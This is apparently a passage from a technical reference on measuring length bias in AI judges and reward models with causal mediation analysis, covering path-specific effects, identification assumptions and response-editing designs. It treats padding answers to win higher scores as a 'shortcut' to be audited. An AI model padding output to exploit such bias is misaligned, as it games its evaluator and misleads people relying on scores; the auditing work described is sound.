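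Pearl states this asymmetry as a theorem, in which the total effect equals the natural direct effect of the change minus the natural indirect effect of the reverse change. Here the reverse change is from long to short. Its natural indirect effect is −1.2, the change in log-odds from removing the two points while keeping the response long, so the total effect is 0.4 − (−1.2) = 1.6. In a linear model, reversing a change only reverses the sign of its effect, so the total effect is the sum of the natural direct and indirect effects of the same change.

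If the analyst measures both effects from the original response, as in Pearl's definitions, they come to 0.4 and 0.8. That leaves 0.4 of the total unassigned. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* calls this quantity the mediated interaction and gives a formula for it that uses all four versions:

mediated interaction = Y(2, M(2)) − Y(0, M(2)) − Y(2, M(0)) + Y(0, M(0)) = 1.6 − 0.8 − 0.4 + 0 = 0.4

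The mediated interaction belongs to neither path alone because it appears only when both length and content change. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* takes an extreme example from Pearl and Dana Mackenzie, in which a drug activates a protein and then works with it to attack a disease. Neither the drug nor the activated protein works alone, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero even though the patient recovers. Similarly, if a judge gave a bonus only to answers that were both long and complete, padding an incomplete answer would gain nothing, and neither would completing a short one. The whole effect of length would then be mediated interaction.

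Interactions also make regression coefficients hard to interpret. Suppose the original response had 200 words and 3 points. An analyst who used total words and total points, instead of the extra amounts, would write the same judge's formula as

log-odds = 0.2 × points − 0.1 × hundreds of words + 0.1 × points × hundreds of words − 1

The negative coefficient on words is the effect of words on a response that makes no points, so it doesn't show that the judge dislikes length in general. At 3 points, 100 more words still raise the log-odds by 0.2. The four versions have the same log-odds under either formula, so the effects computed from them do not change. Subtracting a controlled direct effect from the total is just as unreliable here. With content set at 3 points, the controlled direct effect of 200 more words is 0.4 and the remainder is 1.2, but at 10 points the effect is 1.8 and the remainder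 is −0.2. A negative remainder can't be the effect of the two additional points, since they raise the log-odds at both lengths.

### Assigning the remainder

Robins and Greenland used the word "pure" for an effect that leaves out the mediated interaction and "total" for one that includes it. A pure direct effect and a total indirect effect add up to the overall effect, as do a total direct effect and a pure indirect effect. The two pure effects add up to less than the overall effect when the interaction is positive, and the sum of the two total effects includes the interaction twice. In later papers, Pearl uses "natural indirect effect" for the pure one, 0.8 in the example, whereas Steen and Vansteelandt use it for the total one, 1.2. A reader comparing two papers therefore has to check the formulas.

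Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues (2015), in *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*, call the choice of where to put the interaction "somewhat arbitrary" in many contexts. Averaging the two rows of the table would give 0.6 for the shortcut and 1.0 for the valid route. The analyst could also report the 0.4 as a third part.

For an evaluator, the purpose of the audit can often settle the matter. The following pairing of purposes with effects is this reference's own.

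An auditor may want to know how much a model could gain by padding its current answers. Padding leaves their content unchanged, so this gain is the pure direct effect, 0.4.

A developer may instead plan to make the judge insensitive to length. Pearl discusses a similar change in hiring, where employers can no longer learn an applicant's sex and any remaining difference comes from the indirect effect. A judge that treated every response as if it had the original length would give the elaborated version log-odds of 0.8, the pure indirect effect. This is 0.8 lower than before, so the change removes the total direct effect. The elaborated version would lose twice as much of its lead as the padding audit suggested.

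To decide whether the interaction is deserved, the auditor needs the matching rule, which compares judged quality with actual quality, because the convention does not settle this. Suppose each additional point is worth 0.4 to readers at any length, and words alone are worth nothing. The elaborated response then deserves 0.8, and the interaction is part of the excess. But a point may be more useful when the writer has room to explain it. If readers value the interaction as much as the judge does, the response deserves 1.2 and the excess is only 0.4. Two judges with identical scores could therefore have shortcuts of different sizes if their readers value responses differently.

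### When the cause is the model

On a leaderboard, the cause is the model that wrote the response, so a natural indirect effect through length would include both the shortcut and the valid path from length through content.

To separate them, the analyst needs the path-specific effect, a more general definition that Pearl introduced. It is the change in the outcome when a change in the cause passes only along a chosen set of paths. On every other path, each variable passes on the value it would have had if the cause had not changed. When length is the cause, the natural direct effect is the path-specific effect along the arrow from length to score, and the natural indirect effect is the one along the path through content.

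For the leaderboard, let a be 0 for the baseline model and 1 for the new one. L(a) is the length that model a would write, and M(a, l) is the content it would produce at length l. Y(a, l, m) is the log-odds for a response with length l and content m, where a now stands for the model's other traits, such as tone and formatting. The shortcut is

Y(0, L(1), M(0, L(0))) − Y(0, L(0), M(0, L(0)))

The term before the minus sign is the score for a response with the new model's length but the content the baseline would have produced at its own length. The opening 0 also keeps tone and formatting at the baseline's values. This response would be the baseline's answer padded to the new model's length. If that term used M(0, L(1)) instead of M(0, L(0)), the baseline could use the extra length to make additional points, and the difference would include both paths through length.

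Length is the recanting witness here, since it appears as both L(1) and L(0). *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) introduced the term with the example of AZT, an AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics. Suppose we want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without it. Pneumonia would then have to be present for its direct effect on survival and absent for its effect on antibiotic use, like a witness who changes the story. The effect can still be defined precisely, but it is much harder to estimate. The problem doesn't arise when length is the cause, because a recanting witness has to lie between the cause and the outcome.

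Having four paths from the model to the score also increases the number of ways to split the total effect. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (Le, Tu and colleagues, 2026) splits such a total by switching the paths one at a time, so each step gives one path's effect. Four paths can be switched in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders, and Daniel and colleagues proved that these orders correspond to all the possible splits. If there are interactions, the effect assigned to a path can depend on the order. A third mediator would raise the number of paths to eight and the number of orders to 40,320.

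Daniel and colleagues suggest several ways to simplify the choice. One is to average over all 24 splits, which gives one figure per path, but they know of no intuitive interpretation of the averages when there are two or more mediators. Another is to merge some of the paths. A third is to measure the effect of most interest with everything else at its baseline value, which makes sense when the baseline is a standard treatment. A leaderboard's baseline model has a similar role, and the shortcut formula above already follows this convention. It switches the shortcut before the other three paths, so the shortcut's effect does not depend on their order. There are still six possible orders for dividing the rest of the new model's lead among those three paths.

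## Assumptions needed to identify each path

Some scores in these definitions belong to responses that nobody has written, such as a long answer with only the content its writer would have put in a short one. Data identify an effect if, together with stated assumptions, they allow only one value for it. The standard way to prove that data do not identify an effect, used in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2007), is to find two causal models that agree on all the data but give different values for the effect.

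### The mediation formula

With length as the cause, the difficult quantity is the average of Y(long, M(short)), the score of a long response with the content of a short one. Pearl's mediation formula computes it from ordinary averages:

average of Y(long, M(short)) = Σ over m of (average score of long responses with content m) × (share of short responses with content m)

The formula averages the scores of long responses, weighting each level of content by how often it occurs in short ones. Subtracting the average score of short responses gives the natural direct effect, which is the shortcut.

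In a hypothetical example, an auditor randomly assigns a short or long word limit, classifies each response as complete or incomplete, and records whether it beats a fixed rival.

| | Short limit | Long limit |
|---|---|---|
| Share of responses that are complete | 30% | 80% |
| Win rate of incomplete responses | 40% | 50% |
| Win rate of complete responses | 60% | 70% |
| Overall win rate | 46% | 66% |

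Long responses with the content of short ones would win 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 70% = 56% of the time. The shortcut therefore adds 56 − 46 = 10 percentage points, and the other 10 points come through content.

*An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (Robins, Richardson and Shpitser, 2021) gives the proof. It first splits the responses by M(short), the content they would have under the short limit. It then assumes cross-world independence, which means that M(short) carries no information about Y(long, m), the score of a long response with content m. Finally, it replaces the hypothetical averages with observed ones, which requires consistency and no unmeasured confounding. Positivity ensures that those observed averages exist. *Proximal Path-Specific Inference* (Bai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) states versions of all four assumptions for medical data. Applying them to scored text is this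 reference's own work.

### Consistency and the versions of "longer"

Consistency means that if a response has length x and content m, its observed score is Y(x, m). This requires Y(x, m) to be a single number. But a 200-word answer with three points can reach that length by repeating points, restating the question or hedging every claim, and a judge may score these versions differently.

Suppose a judge adds 0.1 to the log-odds for 100 words of repetition and 0.5 for 100 words of hedging, and neither adds content. The effect of 100 extra words is anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5, depending on the mix. Two careful auditors could report different shortcut effects for the same judge because they padded differently. To restore consistency, an auditor can specify the type of padding or average over a stated mix, such as the padding that a particular model tends to write.

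The total effect of length is even more ambiguous, because a text can be made longer by padding or by elaboration. A word limit lets the writer choose between them, so the resulting effect is specific to that writer and instruction.

### Confounders that leave a trace in the text

Three pairs of variables must have no unmeasured common cause: length and content, length and score, and content and score. Assigning word limits at random satisfies this assumption for the first two pairs but not for the third, because the writer still chooses the content.

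Confounders are easier to account for in studies of evaluators than in studies of patients. Bai and colleagues study whether prenatal care lowers the risk of preterm birth, and they worry that exposure to violence and racism, which birth records omit, may affect both. A reward model receives only a prompt and a response, so a confounder such as the writer's skill can affect the score only through text that the auditor also has. For a pairwise judge, the auditor must also hold fixed the rival response and the order of the two responses. This argument fails for a judge that can search the web or is told which model wrote the response.

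The auditor still has to decide which features of the text to adjust for. Comparing responses only on length and number of points would leave the writer's clarity, for example, as a confounder. Adjusting for the entire text would leave nothing to compare, because responses with identical text also have identical length and content. The auditor therefore has to choose some features between these extremes, and cannot confirm from the collected responses that the list is complete.

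As Robins and colleagues explain, an experiment reveals an omitted common cause of the mediator and the outcome if setting both the cause and the mediator at random gives different outcomes from those observed at the same values. An auditor could commission responses with assigned lengths and numbers of points, then compare their scores with those of ordinary responses that match on both. With text, though, the scores might also differ because the commissioned responses read unnaturally, which would violate the consistency assumption.

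### Combinations that nobody can write

Positivity requires every combination of length and content in the formula to occur. Nobody can make fifty points in twenty words.

The valid route can be harder to estimate than the shortcut. Estimating the shortcut requires long responses with little content, which anyone can write by padding short ones. The pure indirect effect, which measures the valid route, requires short responses with as much content as long ones, and these may be impossible to write. An auditor can avoid needing these condensed responses by changing length first and content second. Short, padded and elaborated responses are then enough to divide the total effect between the two routes, but this method counts any mediated interaction as part of the valid route.

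Some combinations of length and content may also be missing from the data even though they could be written. If a model's longer answers always make more points, its logs contain no padded answers. A regression fitted to those logs will still produce a coefficient for length, but only by extrapolating.

### Independence across worlds

Cross-world independence is the hardest of the four assumptions to judge because it relates content under one word limit to scores under another. Steen and Vansteelandt note that no study design can guarantee it.

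Robins and colleagues give an example in which the mediation formula gives the wrong answer even though there is no ordinary confounding. In their hypothetical studies of ivermectin, a drug for river blindness, people outside a trial choose whether to take it, and those more inclined to accept treatment take it more often. Inside the trial, researchers assign the drug at random, but the same inclination makes people more likely to accept treatment for a side effect that can damage their sight. The inclination therefore affects drug use only outside the trial and eyesight only inside it. No experiment that varies only the setting and the drug can detect this problem.

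Something similar could happen with text. Suppose that under a short limit, writers make three points on technical questions and one point on others. Under a long limit, they make one point half the time and three points half the time on both kinds of question. They also add a worked example to technical answers only, which raises the judge's credit per point from 0.4 to 0.6. The formula multiplies the average credit of 0.5 by the average of two points, so it predicts a score of 1.0 for long responses with short-limit content. The correct score is the average of 3 × 0.6 and 1 × 0.4, which is 1.1.

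Applying the formula separately to technical questions and other questions gives 1.1. The prompt is always available, unlike a patient's inclinations, so an auditor can remove any cross-world dependence that comes from the question by analyzing each prompt separately.

### When an experiment can sample a counterfactual

An auditor may be able to measure a counterfactual score instead of calculating it. *Counterfactual Realizability* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2025) calls a counterfactual distribution realizable if an experimenter can draw samples from it through physical actions. One of its examples is an AI system that issues speeding tickets from traffic video. Auditors suspect that the system penalizes certain car colors, but color might also affect speed if other drivers react to a red car. The natural direct effect compares tickets for two colors while speed stays as it would have been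 with the first. Randomly assigning cars to drivers would not identify this effect if speed and ticketing had a hidden common cause. But the auditors can film a car and change its color in the video, so that the system receives the new color with the original speed.

Padding a response does the same for length. The writer produces the content under the short limit, and the evaluator receives that content padded to the greater length. If the edit changes nothing else that affects the score, the resulting score directly measures Y(long, M(short)). The auditor then no longer needs to assume cross-world independence or the absence of common causes of content and score, and instead relies mainly on the quality of the edit. Park and Lee (2026) make the related point in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* that a mathematically defined counterfactual may still be impossible to measure in an experiment,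 so analysts should state the capabilities they are relying on.

Raghavan and Bareinboim also show that the choice of fairness measure can matter. They simulated two models that screen college applicants, one for admission and one for financial aid. When they trained the models against fairness measures from ordinary experiments, nearly half of 1,000 runs exceeded a 5% threshold for counterfactual unfairness. Giving the two models different names for the same applicant let them train on the counterfactual measure itself, and nearly every run then met the threshold.

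The general rule rests on the physical constraint that a unit can go through each causal mechanism at most once. For example, a patient who has taken a drug cannot undo having taken it, and even an antidote may leave the patient with a tolerance. Under this constraint, and with every separate intervention available, an experiment can sample a counterfactual if and only if none of the variables that produce it has to appear under two different conditions. Y(long, M(short)) meets this requirement because content appears only as it would be under the short limit, and the evaluator scores the text once.

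The constraint is looser for software. Robins and colleagues allow an exception for valid cross-over trials, in which the same subject receives both treatments in turn. A language model can answer a prompt under one word limit and then under another, with no memory of the first run. The second run uses the same prompt and weights but new random numbers, so it is not a perfect repetition.

### Length as a recanting witness

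A variable that the cause affects directly is a recanting witness if both a chosen path and a path outside the chosen set start with the arrow from the cause to that variable. On a leaderboard, where the cause is the model that wrote the response, length is a recanting witness for the shortcut, because the shortcut and the path that runs through length and then content both start with the arrow from the model to length. Avin and colleagues proved in 2005 that, when the diagram has no hidden common causes and the random influences on its variables are independent, data identify a path-specific effect if and only if there is no recanting witness. The data therefore do not identify the shortcut in general. The application to evaluators is this reference's own.

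The judge with the interaction term adds 0.4 to the log-odds per extra point, 0.2 per extra 100 words, and 0.1 times the product of the two. Suppose both models make one extra point for every extra 100 words and differ only in length. The baseline writes no extra words on half the prompts and 200 on the other half, while the new model writes 200 on half and 400 on the other half. The shortcut is the gain from padding each baseline answer to the new model's length, so it depends on how the two models' lengths are paired across prompts, which is the missing information.

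| How the lengths pair up | Shortcut | Path through length and content | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new model adds 200 words to every answer | 0.6 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| It adds 400 words to the baseline's short answers and none to the long ones | 0.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 |

In the first case, padding adds 0.4 to the short answers and 0.8 to the long ones, which already make two extra points. In the second, it adds 0.8 to the short answers and nothing to the long ones. Each model's lengths, content and scores have the same distribution in both cases, so even an experiment that gave each prompt to one model at random could not distinguish the two cases. *Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding* (2012) shows that such indistinguishable pairs also exist when the conflict arises within a group of variables linked by hidden common causes.

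According to Le and colleagues, the standard assumptions still identify the effects along the two paths that avoid the witness, and the sum of the effects along the two that pass through it. For the new model's lead on a leaderboard, these are the effect of making more points at a given length, the effect of tone and other traits, and the combined effect through length. A combined effect can mislead. Bai and colleagues cite analyses in which prenatal care seemed to raise the risk of preterm birth through preeclampsia, a complication of pregnancy. One possible reason is that care leads some mothers to stop smoking, and withdrawal then makes preeclampsia worse. The path from care to preeclampsia that does not involve smoking could still be beneficial.

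For evaluators, some of the missing information is available. In medicine, nobody can observe the same patient's outcomes under both treatments. But when two models answer every prompt in a benchmark, the auditor can compare the two response lengths for each prompt and see which row of the table applies. The recanting witness is therefore a serious obstacle in logs where models answered different prompts, but a much smaller one when they answered the same prompts.

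Some random variation remains within each prompt, so when the baseline happens to write a long answer, it is unclear whether the new model would have done so too. Answering this requires a link between the world with the baseline and the world with the new model. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) calls this kind of link arbitrary and unfalsifiable. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) notes that paired observations or a known simulator can supply one. An auditor could give both models the same random seed, but they would use the same random numbers for different choices, so the link would depend on arbitrary details of the software.

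If shared prompts are not available, the auditor has to assume something about the form of the relationships between variables, estimate a different quantity, or report a range. *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2026) proves that when no possible experiment could sample a counterfactual, data from feasible experiments cannot determine its exact value without such an assumption.

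### Assuming that the effects add up

If length and content did not interact in the judge's score, the shortcut in the example would be 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 regardless of how the lengths paired up, because only the average lengths would matter. A second sufficient assumption is that the relationships are linear and the new model adds the same number of words to every answer, as in the first row of the table. Le and colleagues call the medical equivalent of this assumption strong.

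An auditor can test additivity by padding both responses that make few points and responses that make many. If padding raises the log-odds by the same amount in both groups, additivity is a reasonable assumption for log-odds, though usually not for win rates.

### Splitting the cause into components

Robins and colleagues propose replacing cross-world quantities with interventions on parts of the cause. Their example starts from a trial of a program to stop smoking. Suppose nicotine affects heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and the rest of the cigarette doesn't affect blood pressure. If nothing else confounds blood pressure and heart attacks, the trial's data on smokers and quitters are enough to predict the heart attack rate for nicotine-free cigarettes. The mediation formula still gives the prediction, but it now describes the result of an ordinary intervention, so another trial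 can check it once nicotine-free cigarettes exist.

An auditor might be able to split a request for a fuller answer into a request for more words and a request for more points, then test all four combinations of including or omitting each. The effects are separable only if the request for more words doesn't change the content and the request for more points affects the score only through content. The second condition is doubtful because making more points usually takes more words.

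Steen and Vansteelandt point out that placebo trials use the same idea to separate a drug's chemical effect from the effect of expecting to get better. If side effects reveal who got the drug, the separation fails, so some trials use an active placebo that imitates the side effects. Padding can fail in a similar way. A judge that rewards length when the added text looks substantive may still penalize obvious filler. Padding that resembles ordinary prose is closer to an active placebo.

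On a leaderboard, splitting the model into components does not isolate the shortcut, because both paths through length start with the same arrow and any component that changes length affects both. The auditor has to separate the length that limits the writer from the length that the evaluator receives, which again means editing the response.

### Drawing the two lengths independently

Another approach is to identify a different quantity. The analyst draws two lengths at random and lets one affect the score and the other affect the content, so no single response has to have two lengths. Díaz introduced such effects in 2023 as "recanting twins".

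In the first term for the example's shortcut, the length comes from the new model and averages 300 extra words, while the content fits an independently drawn baseline length and averages one extra point. The judge's average log-odds are then 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 1.3. When both lengths come from the baseline, the average is 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.7. The difference is 0.6 in both rows of the table, which equals the natural shortcut in the first row but is 50% larger than the natural shortcut in the second.

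Twin effects are zero when a path carries no effect in any case, so they can help to show whether a shortcut exists. They also have the same sign as the natural effects if the path works in the same direction in every case. In simulations by Le and colleagues covering 320 settings without that condition, the two kinds of effect disagreed in sign 5% to 43% of the time and gave different rankings of the paths 15% to 56% of the time. The disagreement depended strongly on the correlation between the witness's values under the two treatments.

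The auditor can capture that correlation by drawing both lengths from answers to the same prompt, so that differences between prompts no longer distort the result. When each model's length is constant for a given prompt, the twin effects are 0.6 in the first row and 0.4 in the second, the same as the natural effects. The twin and natural effects get closer as a model's answers to the same prompt vary less in length. Drawing within prompts costs money because it requires several answers per prompt, but it needs no untestable assumption about how the draws pair up.

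*Path-specific Effects Based on Information Accounts of Causality* (Gong and Zhu, 2021) goes further and defines path effects with an independent copy of all the random influences, so that a recanting witness never prevents identification. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (Wu, Bai and Cui, 2026) warns that replacing an individual's value with independent draws loses the characteristics shared by that individual's outcomes. This loss seems acceptable for a leaderboard, because readers care about how models behave over many prompts, not in one particular run.

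### Using proxies for what nobody measured

Two papers from 2026 relax the requirement to measure everything. Bai and colleagues allow hidden common causes if the data include suitable proxies for them. Wu and colleagues use two proxies to allow the recanting witness itself to be hidden. Both methods recover the path from the cause through a later mediator without passing through the witness.

When length is the witness, the path that bypasses it runs from the model through content at a given length, so neither method recovers the shortcut from the model through length to the score. They could recover it only in a diagram where content determines length, because content would then be the witness and the shortcut would bypass it.

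Wu and colleagues' method might suit that diagram, since content is hard to measure exactly. One proxy could be a program's count of the claims in a response, and the other a reader's rating of its coverage. The reader's rating must be unrelated to length, the program's count and which model wrote the response, among responses with the same true content. The program's count must be unrelated to length and score among responses with the same true content from the same model. A program that finds more claims in wordier text would violate this second condition. If content takes a limited number of values, each proxy must take at least as many.

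### Reporting a range

Without cross-world independence, the data may still limit the effect to a range. Robins and colleagues give the tightest possible bounds when the mediator and outcome are both binary. For the table of complete and incomplete responses, the mediation formula gave a shortcut of 10 points, but the bounds run from −26 to +34 points, so the win rates are also consistent with a judge that penalizes length.

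An additional assumption can narrow the range. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) treats cross-world probabilities as possible assumptions because no trial can measure them. It cites the result that assuming a treatment never does harm can tighten bounds. If padding never turned a win into a loss, the shortcut effect could not be negative, and the range would shrink to 0 to +34. This assumption is risky for current evaluators because lengthened solutions fared worse with the four newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested.

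A sensitivity analysis varies the unknown quantity and reports how the answer changes. In the leaderboard example, let r be the correlation between the two models' lengths across prompts. Then

shortcut = 0.5 + 0.1 × r

The value for the shortcut ranges from 0.4 when r is −1 to 0.6 when r is +1. An auditor who has only separate logs for the two models should report the whole range. If both models answered the same prompts, the auditor can calculate r and report a single number.

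## Estimating path effects by editing responses

Editing a response can provide scores that are missing from ordinary data, but the resulting estimate can be no more accurate than the edit. Researchers usually have a language model do the editing, and it often changes more than it was told to.

### Four versions of each answer

The following design was put together for this reference, although earlier studies have used parts of it. For each prompt, the auditor prepares the four versions from the worked example: original, padded, dense (the "condensed" version, with more points at the original length) and elaborated. The judge with the interaction gives them log-odds scores of 0, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6, respectively.

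| Comparison | What changes | What stays fixed | Effect | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padded − original | Length | Original content | Shortcut | 0.4 |
| Elaborated − dense | Length | Added content | Shortcut | 0.8 |
| Dense − original | Content | Original length | Valid route | 0.8 |
| Elaborated − padded | Content | Greater length | Valid route | 1.2 |

An auditor who reports all four differences does not have to choose whether to change length or content first. Each effect is 0.4 larger when the other factor is at its higher level, and that 0.4 is the mediated interaction. If the four scores have independent random errors of equal size, the interaction needs twice as many prompts as the effects for the same precision, because it combines four errors and each difference combines two.

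The extra points should be ones that the original writer would have made with more room, because the valid path runs through that writer's content. One way to get them is to ask the same model for an answer 200 words longer and list the points it adds. The longer answer is the elaborated version, and an editor creates the dense version by fitting the same points into the original length. If the editor added its own points, the result would partly measure the editor's knowledge.

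Padding a response and elaborating on it need different instructions. A prompt in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) suits padding because it calls for sentences that are on topic but redundant, with no new information. The prompt that Fein and colleagues used is closer to an instruction to elaborate.

The pairs Soumik gave five judges cover only part of this design. The expansion pairs compare a padded answer with its original. In the truncation pairs, the complete answer has more words and more content, so the judges' strong preference for it is a total effect. A judge that only counted words would also have chosen the complete answer every time.

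### Rewriting twice

Suppose an auditor has a language model lengthen an answer, then compares the new score with the old one. The model may also have corrected the spelling, tidied the layout or changed the tone, in which case the auditor would wrongly attribute the effect of those changes to length.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, address this problem by having the model rewrite its own rewrite in the opposite direction. They then compare the two rewrites and leave out the original's score:

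for a short original: score(lengthened) − score(lengthened, then shortened)

for a long original: score(shortened, then lengthened) − score(shortened)

One example tests whether starting a film review with a vowel affects its reward, which it should not. The original review starts with a vowel, is full of typos, and gets a reward of −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant but also fixed the typos, and the reward rose to −5.6. When GPT-4o then restored the vowel, the reward stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite therefore suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by 2.0, while comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of 0.

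Reber and colleagues proved that the average difference is an unbiased estimate of the attribute's effect under two assumptions. First, the side effects of rewriting must have the same distribution in both directions. For example, GPT-4o must be as likely to fix typos when it adds a vowel as when it removes one. Second, the reward must be a sum of two parts, one that depends on the side effects and one that depends on the attribute and on whatever rewriting never changes. They present these assumptions as sufficient conditions, and use the theorem to show that imperfect rewrites can work at all.

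They also ran two tests in which they knew roughly what the answer should be. In the first, they planted typos only in reviews that started with a vowel. As they raised the share of misspelled words, the simple difference in average reward between the two groups and the single-rewrite estimate both became more negative, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

The second test measured the effect of length on a classifier that detects positive sentiment, used in place of a reward model. Length should hardly affect this classifier. They resampled about 9,000 film reviews so that length and positive sentiment ranged from unrelated to perfectly matched. The simple difference in scores between long and short reviews varied greatly across the samples. The single-rewrite estimate was close to zero but drifted downward, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed the same.

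For several leading reward models, the simple difference between long and short responses gave a much larger effect of length than the double rewrite did. Reber and colleagues infer that the reported length bias "may actually be mainly an artifact" of naive evaluation. "Artifact" is a little strong, because the simple difference partly reflects credit for the additional content of long responses, and that credit is real and often deserved. One of the reward models was an attempt to remove length bias from another. The double rewrite suggests that this attempt achieved less than the simple difference indicates, and that it may have introduced a penalty for complexity.

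### Whether the errors cancel for length

GPT-4o's instruction for length was to make the answer longer or shorter "but change *nothing* else", with no guidance on where extra words should come from. A model often lengthens an answer by adding an explanation or an example, and often shortens one by dropping content. The rewrites can therefore change content differently in each direction, which violates the assumption that side effects have the same distribution in both.

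A calculation made for this reference uses the judge without the interaction, which gives 0.4 per point and 0.2 per 100 words, so 200 words of padding add 0.4. It assumes that lengthening an answer by 200 words adds one point on average, and that shortening it by 200 words removes half a point.

| Starting response | Single-rewrite estimate | Double-rewrite estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.8 | 0.6 |
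| Long | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Equal numbers of both | 0.7 | 0.7 |

For a short original, the double rewrite compares a lengthened answer with its shortened version. Both contain the point that GPT-4o added, except for what shortening removed, so the error is the value of half a point, or 0.2. For a long original, the second step adds a whole point, so the error is 0.4. Rewriting twice cancels the spelling corrections, but it only swaps the content errors of the two groups, so the average error does not improve.

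This result depends on each kind of edit changing content by the same amount whether it comes first or second. Shortening might remove less content when it comes second, because GPT-4o could delete the filler it had just added. For an evaluator that rewards content, both errors are positive, so the double rewrite tends to overstate the shortcut. If anything, the small length effects that Reber and colleagues found would then be overestimates.

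The test with the sentiment classifier could not have revealed this problem, because a sentiment classifier gives no credit for additional facts. A better test would use a scorer that counts only points of content. Such a scorer has no shortcut by construction, so any effect of length measured with the double rewrite would come from content that the edits added or removed.

The published samples show how the method helps and how rewriting can change content. In one, an answer of about 70 words explains why it feels good to shake a limb after stretching. GPT-4o expanded it to about 120 words, then cut that version to about 55, keeping the main points both times. The original received a reward of 0.113, the longer version 0.127 and the shorter one 0.138. The estimated effect of length is +0.013 with the single rewrite and −0.011 with the double rewrite. The original contained a garbled clause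 that GPT-4o repaired in both rewrites, which may be why it scored lowest.

The appendix also lists rewards for eight other answers from the same set. Averaging them for this reference gives an effect of 0.019 with one rewrite and 0.002 with two. Eight answers are too few to estimate an effect, but all four that began short scored higher after two rewrites than they did originally. In one of them, a list of the advantages of solid-state drives, the first rewrite added a comparison with hard disks and a remark about compact devices, and both remained after the second rewrite shortened the answer.

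Content that survives both rewrites cancels out only if the reward is additive. With the interaction, if a short answer gained two points in the first rewrite and kept them in the second, it would be elaborated after one rewrite and dense after two. The estimate would then be 1.6 − 0.8 = 0.8, which is the effect of the shortcut at the higher level of content. Padding the original would give 0.4.

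The four-version design can use the same idea without a second rewrite if one model rewrites all four versions, paraphrasing the original at the same length. The model's habits, such as fixing typos, then affect every score in the comparison.

### Editing length and content separately

Kim and colleagues gave separate instructions for the two kinds of edit. They started with 50,000 preference pairs in which the preferred response was longer. From these, they had GPT-4o-mini produce about 945,000 edited pairs, split almost equally between the two kinds.

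Content-fixed edits change the length of one response to match the other by adding or removing filler, redundant phrases and repeated sentences, by paraphrasing, or by changing the format. Comparing the edited response with the original measures the shortcut. Length-fixed edits change the content at a given length, as the dense version does, by removing details, adding examples, substituting facts, or turning figurative language into literal statements, but many of them make the content worse.

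Responses are sorted into five length bins, with boundaries at 41, 98, 204 and 377 tokens, and two responses count as equally long if they fall in the same bin. This stops small differences from counting as changes in length, but the bins are so wide that an edit that counts as keeping length fixed can still double it, for example from 100 to 200 tokens.

Turning prose into bullet points is also a doubtful way to vary only length, because the change in format could itself affect the score. Soumik gave the five judges pairs of responses with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown with headings, bullets and bold type. For four of the judges, the share of verdicts favoring markdown exceeded the share favoring prose by 0.40 to 0.76.

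To remove failed edits, Kim and colleagues trained a classifier to tell whether two responses have the same meaning. They labeled every content-fixed pair as equivalent and every length-fixed pair as different, without checking the labels. They then applied the classifier to the same collection, and it rejected about 1% of the length-fixed pairs and a smaller share of the content-fixed ones. These low rejection rates are weak evidence that the edits succeeded, because the classifier could have achieved them just by recognizing which kind of instruction had produced each pair. If GPT-4o-mini regularly added a claim when padding, the classifier would have learned from the labels to accept it.

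In one sample edit, for example, the original says that a musician's albums were among the best-selling solo albums ever released. The version with "redundant sentences" repeats this and adds that it shows the musician's "enduring popularity and influence", which a strict reader might count as a new claim.

### The flip ratio

To find pairs affected by length, Kim and colleagues recorded how often a content-fixed edit reversed the evaluator's preference:

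flip ratio = number of reversed preferences / number of edited comparisons

A pair counted as length-biased if its ratio exceeded 0.5, which was true of 23,651 of the 49,861 pairs (47.4%). Most pairs had a ratio near 0 or near 1.

The 47% figure depends on how close the two scores were to begin with, as win rates do, so it is not the shortcut's share of the effect of length. For example, a shortcut of 0.4 can reverse a lead of 0.3 but not one of 0.5. The sample also contained only pairs in which annotators had preferred the longer response, so the percentage would probably differ in an ordinary collection of pairs.

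Each comparison also has the single-rewrite problem, because it sets an edited response against an unedited one. If the evaluator is biased for or against GPT-4o-mini's style, all the edits of one response could reverse the preference together, which would also produce ratios near 1.

Some preferences would reverse after any edit. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, asked a language model 919 medical questions. Changing the patient's gender altered 14.9% of its answers and paraphrasing a sentence altered 14.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant. They recommend comparing each targeted edit with a paraphrase that changes a similar share of the tokens. The equivalent baseline for the flip ratio would be the ratio after paraphrases that leave length unchanged.

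Yang and colleagues also point out that counting flips discards information, since a fall in probability from 0.95 to 0.85 counts as no change. The average signed change in score keeps this information and shows whether the evaluator favors longer or shorter text.

### Training on the edits

Kim and colleagues then used the edits to retrain reward models. When shortening the longer response, A, reversed the preference, they added the shortened A to the training data as the loser to B. They also added length-fixed edits of the same responses, each as the loser to its original. The final set had 412,286 comparisons.

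These labels rest on assumptions too. The preference for B over the shortened A came from the evaluator, not a person, so the label would be wrong if shortening had removed something useful. A length-fixed edit is supposed to be worse than its original, but one type adds examples. The sample edit of this type names two of the musician's hit singles, and many readers would prefer it.

The table shows results for a baseline reward model and for the same model after full retraining.

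| Test | Score from guessing | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs where people preferred a much shorter response | 50% | 24.9% | 49.3% |
| RewardBench, average | 50% | 48.6% | 50.6% |
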